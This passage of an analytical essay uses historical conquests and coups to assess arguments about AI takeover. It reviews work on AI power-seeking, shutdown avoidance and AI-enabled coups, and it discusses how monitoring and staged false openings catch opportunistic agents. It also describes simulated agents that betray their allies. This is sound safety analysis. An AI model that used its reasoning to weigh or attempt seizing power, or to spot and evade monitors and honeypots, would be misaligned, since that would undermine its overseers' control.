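Geddes did not pick her countries at random, and military defeat is a crude measure of foreign threat, so she does not claim to have refuted Skocpol. A looser measure might count Mexico and Nicaragua as threatened, but Geddes replies that it would also add dozens of cases in which a threatened country had no revolution.

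She still values studies of successes for showing how events came about and for suggesting explanations. Such studies can also refute a claim that some condition is necessary, though she does not discuss this use. For example, Pizarro's success at Cajamarca disproves the claim that nobody can capture an empire's ruler without planning it months ahead, but it can't show how often such an attempt would work.

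The right failures to compare depend on the question. Collier and Mahoney's *Insights and Pitfalls* argues that misunderstandings about the outcome under study sometimes hold up debates about selection bias. In Syria, for example, a researcher asking why Assad fell needs to compare his government with weak governments that survived, but one asking why HTS replaced him needs to compare HTS with rival rebel groups.

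### Hidden plans and invented ones

Plotters have good reason to write nothing down and to burn what they do write, so a planned seizure may leave the same documents as an improvised one. The lack of a written plan is stronger evidence of improvisation when the likely planners would have left records. Suppose that a seizure is equally likely to have been planned or improvised, and that secretive plotters leave surviving documents of their plans 20 per cent of the time. If historians find none, the chance that there was a plan falls only from 50 to 44 per cent. For an army staff that would leave such documents 90 per cent of the time, finding none lowers the chance to 9 per cent.

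Victors may invent a plan or exaggerate one, as Cortés did in parts of his letters. The Bolsheviks exaggerated the capture of the Winter Palace in 1920, when they marked its third anniversary by staging it as a mass assault with thousands of performers. Soviet books later printed a photograph of the performance as if it showed the real event. Other victors deny that they had a plan, because a spontaneous uprising sounds more legitimate than a conspiracy. Historians therefore can't assume that every seizure was less planned than its leaders said, and have to ask what each leader stood to gain from the story.

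### Remedies and their limits

Historians can't remove hindsight bias just by trying harder. In Fischhoff's experiments, telling people to ignore the outcome reduced the bias only from 10.8 to 9.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Changing the evidence people use is more promising.

Counting attempts is the most direct remedy for missing failures, and scholars of coups have done this most extensively. But researchers have to decide what counts as an attempt. If protesters outside a palace invade it, a researcher may record a coup if they take power and a riot if they don't, so the outcome still affects which events are counted. Existing lists of coups also don't record how much planning went into each.

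Documents written before the outcome protect against faulty memory. In another study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their predictions. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. Even an honest general's memoirs are likely to contain the same error.

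Cortés's letter of October 1520 and Lenin's of September 1917 are valuable because neither man knew how things would end, though both were trying to persuade someone. Historians can also reintroduce hindsight through the documents they choose. Lenin proposed starting the rising in Moscow and Helsinki as well as Petrograd, and a historian who quoted only the Petrograd letter would make him look more far-sighted than he was. It is fairest to read everything an actor proposed in the relevant months, including the ideas that came to nothing.

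Comparing a success with a similar failure can show whether a supposed cause of the success was also present in the failure. Soto is a good match for Pizarro, since he used the same method after seeing it work. But the two expeditions differed in climate, enemies and local politics, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of them. A researcher who already has a theory can also usually find a pair that suits it. Gisselquist, in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development*, reports that political scientists often find the rules for choosing cases impossibly hard to follow, and that many choose cases for practical reasons and construct the comparison afterwards.

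Historians can also state their counterfactuals, or what they think would have happened if one thing had been different. The vague claim that Cortés's alliance with Tlaxcala was decisive is easier to dispute when it is restated as "If Tlaxcala had turned him away in July 1520, he would not have taken Tenochtitlan the following year." Other historians could then ask whether he might have reached the coast, how many reinforcements were due there, and whether other cities would have joined him. Nobody can rerun the war to find out who is right, and a historian who knows how it ended will find some alternatives much easier to imagine than others.

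## What the cases can show about AI agents with limited foresight

Some people who doubt that AI could take over find reassurance in its limited foresight. Their argument has three steps:

1. Taking power from the people who hold it requires a long plan, worked out in advance.
2. An agent with limited computation cannot find such a plan, because the world is too complicated to predict that far ahead.
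3. Such an agent will therefore either not seek power or fail to get it.

Barak and Edelman's argument about chaos is similar. The historical cases are mainly evidence against step 1. Pizarro captured Atahualpa a day after first seeing his army, and the Bolsheviks took Petrograd by steps that their leaders mostly chose within days, so a long plan isn't necessary. These successes don't show how often short plans work, and most of the winners had advantages that an AI agent might lack.

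The cases are little help with step 2, which may well be true. But without step 1, it no longer follows that the agent would fail. Nor does it follow that the agent would not try. That would require agents to try only when they can see the whole way to success, and people often try when they can't. However, the conquerors and plotters already wanted power, land or gold, and historians study them because they acted on that desire. Their record can't show whether an AI agent would want power at all.

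### Kokotajlo's three conquerors

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo draws lessons about AI from the conquests of Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean ports. He argues that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even with a tiny share of the world's resources, only somewhat better technology and cunning than its opponents, little knowledge of the region, and infighting. An AI system might therefore take over in mildly favourable circumstances without godlike technology. Kokotajlo was answering people who thought that taking over the world would require more power than everyone else combined.

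Kokotajlo credits the conquerors with both ambitious long-term plans and improvisation. Improvisation is the better explanation for Cortés and Pizarro. He also says that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513, but Albuquerque failed to take Aden that year. These corrections mostly strengthen his conclusion, because if the conquerors needed less planning than he thought, an AI agent might need less too.

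Kokotajlo explains the conquistadors' success partly by their experience. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left, even though they knew the country better. The Spaniards had done this sort of thing before, and their opponents had never faced it. This fits the view that a template can take the place of foresight.

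Kokotajlo anticipated the charge of cherry-picking. He thinks three such conquerors from one small region in one period can hardly be a coincidence, and says the conquistadors' few successes were not picked from among many failures. He had also predicted a third case from Cortés and Pizarro, and found Albuquerque the same morning. But he is wrong about the failures, since at least five other sizeable expeditions within about twenty years of Cortés's victory won no empire. Finding Albuquerque is also weak evidence, because anyone looking for a successful conqueror will probably find one. The three successes may still have had a common cause, but they don't show how likely any single attempt was to succeed.

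Readers also objected that Kokotajlo had neglected disease. One of them, Matthew Barnett, argued that disease had destroyed American societies and that technology and strategy had relatively little to do with it. Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. Even if it had cut the Americans' strength by 90 per cent, he said, a small force would still have beaten an opponent 1,000 times its size, rather than 10,000 times. Barnett thought that a society which loses nine-tenths of its people also loses its chain of command, and so keeps much less than a tenth of its strength. The 90 per cent figure they were discussing doesn't fit the years of conquest, because most of Mexico's population loss came afterwards.

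Kokotajlo first responded by limiting his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew this caveat after reading what he called "three giant history books". He was probably right about disease, but he should have kept a caveat about rulers who already have many enemies. Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war, and Cortés relied on people who had been fighting the Mexica for generations.

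Before he started reading, he published predictions so that he could not simply fit the facts to what he already believed. He later marked them himself:

| Prediction | Confidence | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers of Cortés's allies and enemies killed by disease were within a factor of ten of each other | 80% | Right, though the book gave no figures |
| He would conclude that Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without disease | 80% | Right |
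| He would find evidence that disease helped the Spaniards keep control later | 60% | Probably wrong |
| The Mexica understood Spanish weapons and tactics worse than the Spaniards understood theirs | 80% | Right |
| The Mexica had a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning | 65% | Unclear |
| Steel armour mattered most in Mexico, then horses, steel weapons and guns | 20% | Wrong, as he put horses first |
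| Pizarro designed his strategy to learn from Cortés | 90% | Right |

Publishing predictions protects well against hindsight, but a reader pointed out that the criteria for marking them were vague. Kokotajlo also marked them using Prescott's nineteenth-century histories, which did much to establish the heroic version of Cortés. He thought Cortés could have won without disease, partly on the grounds that Cortés had already ruled Mexico for several months before it arrived. That claim goes back to Cortés's own letters, and Restall thinks Moctezuma was in charge for nearly all of that time.

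### How much planning does power-seeking need?

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists conditions that an AI agent would normally have to meet before it sought power in ways nobody intended. The agent must be able to search over plans, choose one and carry it out without drifting from it. The plans it considers must include one for getting power, and its planning must drive what it does. The agent must also care about outcomes in the world over a period long enough to get power and use it.

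None of this requires a long plan. Carlsmith's condition about time concerns how far ahead an agent cares about outcomes, which can be much further than it can foresee. Castro cared about who would rule Cuba for years to come, but he could not foresee how he would survive his first week ashore. How far ahead an agent must care depends on how quickly it can get power. In Carlsmith's example, an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into extra computers, even if they would be useful. If those computers were unprotected, ten minutes might be enough.

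Carlsmith thinks existing agents already meet many of these conditions. He is less sure that seeking power would be worth their while. His framework compares the agent's best option that involves no power-seeking, worth S, with an attempt that has a chance p of success. Let A be the value of the power gained, I the cost to the agent of doing things it dislikes on the way, and F the value of failing. Simplifying a little, the attempt is worthwhile if:

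p(A − I) + (1 − p)F > S

Suppose S is 60, A is 100 and F is 0. An agent with no inhibitions should act once its chance of success, p, passes 60 per cent. If it dislikes having to lie enough to lower A by 20, p must pass 75 per cent. If the dislike lowers A by 50, the agent should not act even if success is certain. Capozza's rule for coups is much the same, with fewer terms. An opportunist only has to notice when events have raised p, and needs no plan for raising it.

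Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk assumes a system that could take over very easily and in many ways. Such a system could ignore the consequences of failure and choose a way that avoided anything it disliked doing. An agent that has to rely on opportunities as they arise would usually be much weaker, so its incentives are harder to predict. The cases of Cortés and Pizarro, who took risks that most people would refuse, show what very ambitious people with little fear of failure can do. An AI agent might have neither trait.

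In an earlier version of the essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith adds that a takeover need not begin with the aim of taking over. An AI system might start by seeking a little more freedom or more resources, as people often do, though he expects that at some point it would have to aim at takeover directly. The soldiers in Mali, by their own account, started with a complaint. One reader objected that an AI might do better by selling its work and buying what it wanted than by starting a fight it could lose. Lawful trade would raise S in the formula.

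### Would an agent want power?

If power is useful for almost any goal, perhaps we should expect agents to seek it even when we know nothing about their goals. Tarsney (2025) tests this idea mathematically in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treating power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for them, that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to pick it. If the extra options extend in every direction, the agent is almost certain to pick it.

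But many positions can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the "veto" position, an agent can rule out any one of them, which leaves the others with a one-third chance each. In the "boost" position, it can raise any one of them to a one-half chance, which leaves the others with one-sixth each. An agent that is happy with all but one outcome prefers the veto, because the veto guarantees it an acceptable outcome, while the boost gives it only a five-in-six chance of one. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the boost, which gives that outcome a one-half chance instead of one-third. So we can't predict which position an agent would choose without knowing more about its goals.

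Tarsney finds some truth in the idea that agents tend to seek power, but concludes that it may predict little unless they have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. An agent that only exploits openings would rarely have such a chance. Most openings are more like the choice facing mutineers, who can accept their back pay or risk everything by trying to seize the palace.

His results are also hard to apply to agents with limited foresight, because he assumes that an agent maximises expected utility and judges each position by the best strategy available from it. An agent that can't look far ahead may not see how power could be useful later, and might pass up an opening that a better planner would take. But if training has given it a habit of collecting resources, because they helped with many tasks, it might take the opening without foreseeing the consequences.

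Thorstad separates three claims that people often confuse: that power may be useful for many goals, that agents may pursue it, and that they may pursue enough of it to permanently disempower humanity if they succeed. Only the third claim supports the fear of catastrophe, and he finds the leading defences of it too weak. For example, a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, but that alone is no reason to expect it to disempower anyone.

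Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which implies that agents with most goals will avoid being shut down because shutdown leaves them with no further options. He imagines adding "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. By the same reasoning, most agents would go there. If a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland is hardly different from being shut down, the number of options open to it is a poor guide to its behaviour.

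Thorstad's evidence from an actual model is less convincing. He asked GPT-4o, now an old model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, and it refused for sensible reasons. One answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what an agent will do over thousands of actions. His main objection still applies to opportunists as much as to planners, since someone who thinks robbing a bank is wrong will still think so when the vault is open. Tarsney does not dispute this, and he does not claim that the goals of real AI agents will resemble random ones.

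### How an AI agent differs from a conquistador

Several differences favour the agent. People can run many copies of one model, and the copies might cooperate better than Pizarro and Almagro did. Carlsmith thinks copies are more likely than different models to share long-term goals, though each copy could also want power only for itself. An agent can also act so quickly that it could replan many times before anyone had read the first alert, which makes foresight less necessary. Developers also train models on enormous amounts of text, which probably includes much about coups, revolutions and Cajamarca, whereas Pizarro knew only what he had seen or heard.

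An AI agent that knows the templates from earlier seizures of power may still fail, as Guevara did in Bolivia, and the people defending against it can study the same cases. Kokotajlo gives the example of Japan in the 1850s, where the Dutch had warned the government that an American expedition was coming and the man in charge stayed well away from the visitors. An AI agent would face people who know at least as much about earlier seizures of power as the Japanese did.

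Other differences put the agent at a disadvantage. People own, power and repair the computers it runs on, and they can switch it off. Cortés also depended on others for food and shelter, but the Tlaxcalans could not switch him off. Developers can record what an agent writes and does, and test it before release. If its attempt fails, they can retrain the model and replace the copies they control. The retrained model might not keep the same aim, whereas Albuquerque came back to Goa with the same aim and more experience.

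An improviser depends heavily on being able to recover from mistakes. Suppose that taking power requires ten steps and the agent has a 90 per cent chance of getting each one right. If any mistake ends the attempt, it succeeds 35 per cent of the time. If it can retry each failed step once, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If people notice half of the failures and stop the agent before it can retry, it succeeds 57 per cent of the time. Monitoring therefore lowers the agent's chance of success even though its foresight stays the same.

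Developers can also stage false openings, for example by leaving a password where the agent will find it. Suppose nine openings in ten are staged and the agent can't tell which. If it takes the first one it sees, it will reveal itself nine times in ten. A patient planner might wait until it was more confident that an opening was real, so limited foresight could make a power-seeking agent easier to catch.

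### Agents working for a plotter

An AI agent with no ambitions of its own might still help an ambitious person seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to stage a coup, even in an established democracy. They mean systems that surpass top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects.

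Even dictators now need soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders. Those people can refuse, as soldiers in Lisbon did in 1974, and anyone the plotters approach may inform on them. A plotter who could use loyal AI systems instead would face much less risk of being disobeyed or informed on. Thorstad's objection doesn't apply to such a coup, because the wish for power comes from a person.

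In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that such a coup would also make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power. The plotters would have to trust the AI to carry out the seizure and could not easily use other people to control it at the same time. The plotters would create this opportunity themselves, so no AI agent would need to plan it.

### Evidence from 2026

By late 2026 the best AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The research organisation METR tracks this ability. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, then fit a curve relating that time to the agent's chance of success. They usually quote the task length at which the agent has a 50 per cent chance of success.

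In the original data, this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The estimates for long tasks are rough because METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

These figures measure how much work an agent can finish, not how far ahead it plans. An agent can get through a day's programming by writing some code, running it, reading the error message and trying again. The trend is therefore only weak evidence against step 2, but it is better evidence against step 1 because it suggests that agents can complete long tasks without fully planning them at the start.

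Experiments on taking power mostly use simulated societies of language-model agents. *Human Values Matter* (2026) gives examples from a simulated town where researchers assigned values to agents. In one log, an agent with power as a value noticed that two neighbours were short of cash, proposed an alliance to one of them and attacked it. In another, the agent considered a factory merger but set it aside as a long-term strategy. It then invited a neighbour to join an attack on someone else, and attacked that neighbour. This looks like opportunism with very little planning. But the researchers had assigned the agent power as a value and chose these logs to illustrate its effects, so the logs don't show what agents would do without it.

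*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a simulation in which one agent has a formal right to take everything left in a shared pool. In earlier simulations of this kind, agents had equal powers or followed rules imposed from outside. Because the agent has its power from the start, the simulation can test whether it abuses that power, but not how it would get it.

A more useful experiment would give agents an ordinary goal, with no instruction to value power, and offer them chances to gain power that took one, five or twenty steps. If they took only the short ones, limited foresight probably held them back. If they didn't take even the one-step chances, their goals would be the more likely explanation, unless they suspected a test.
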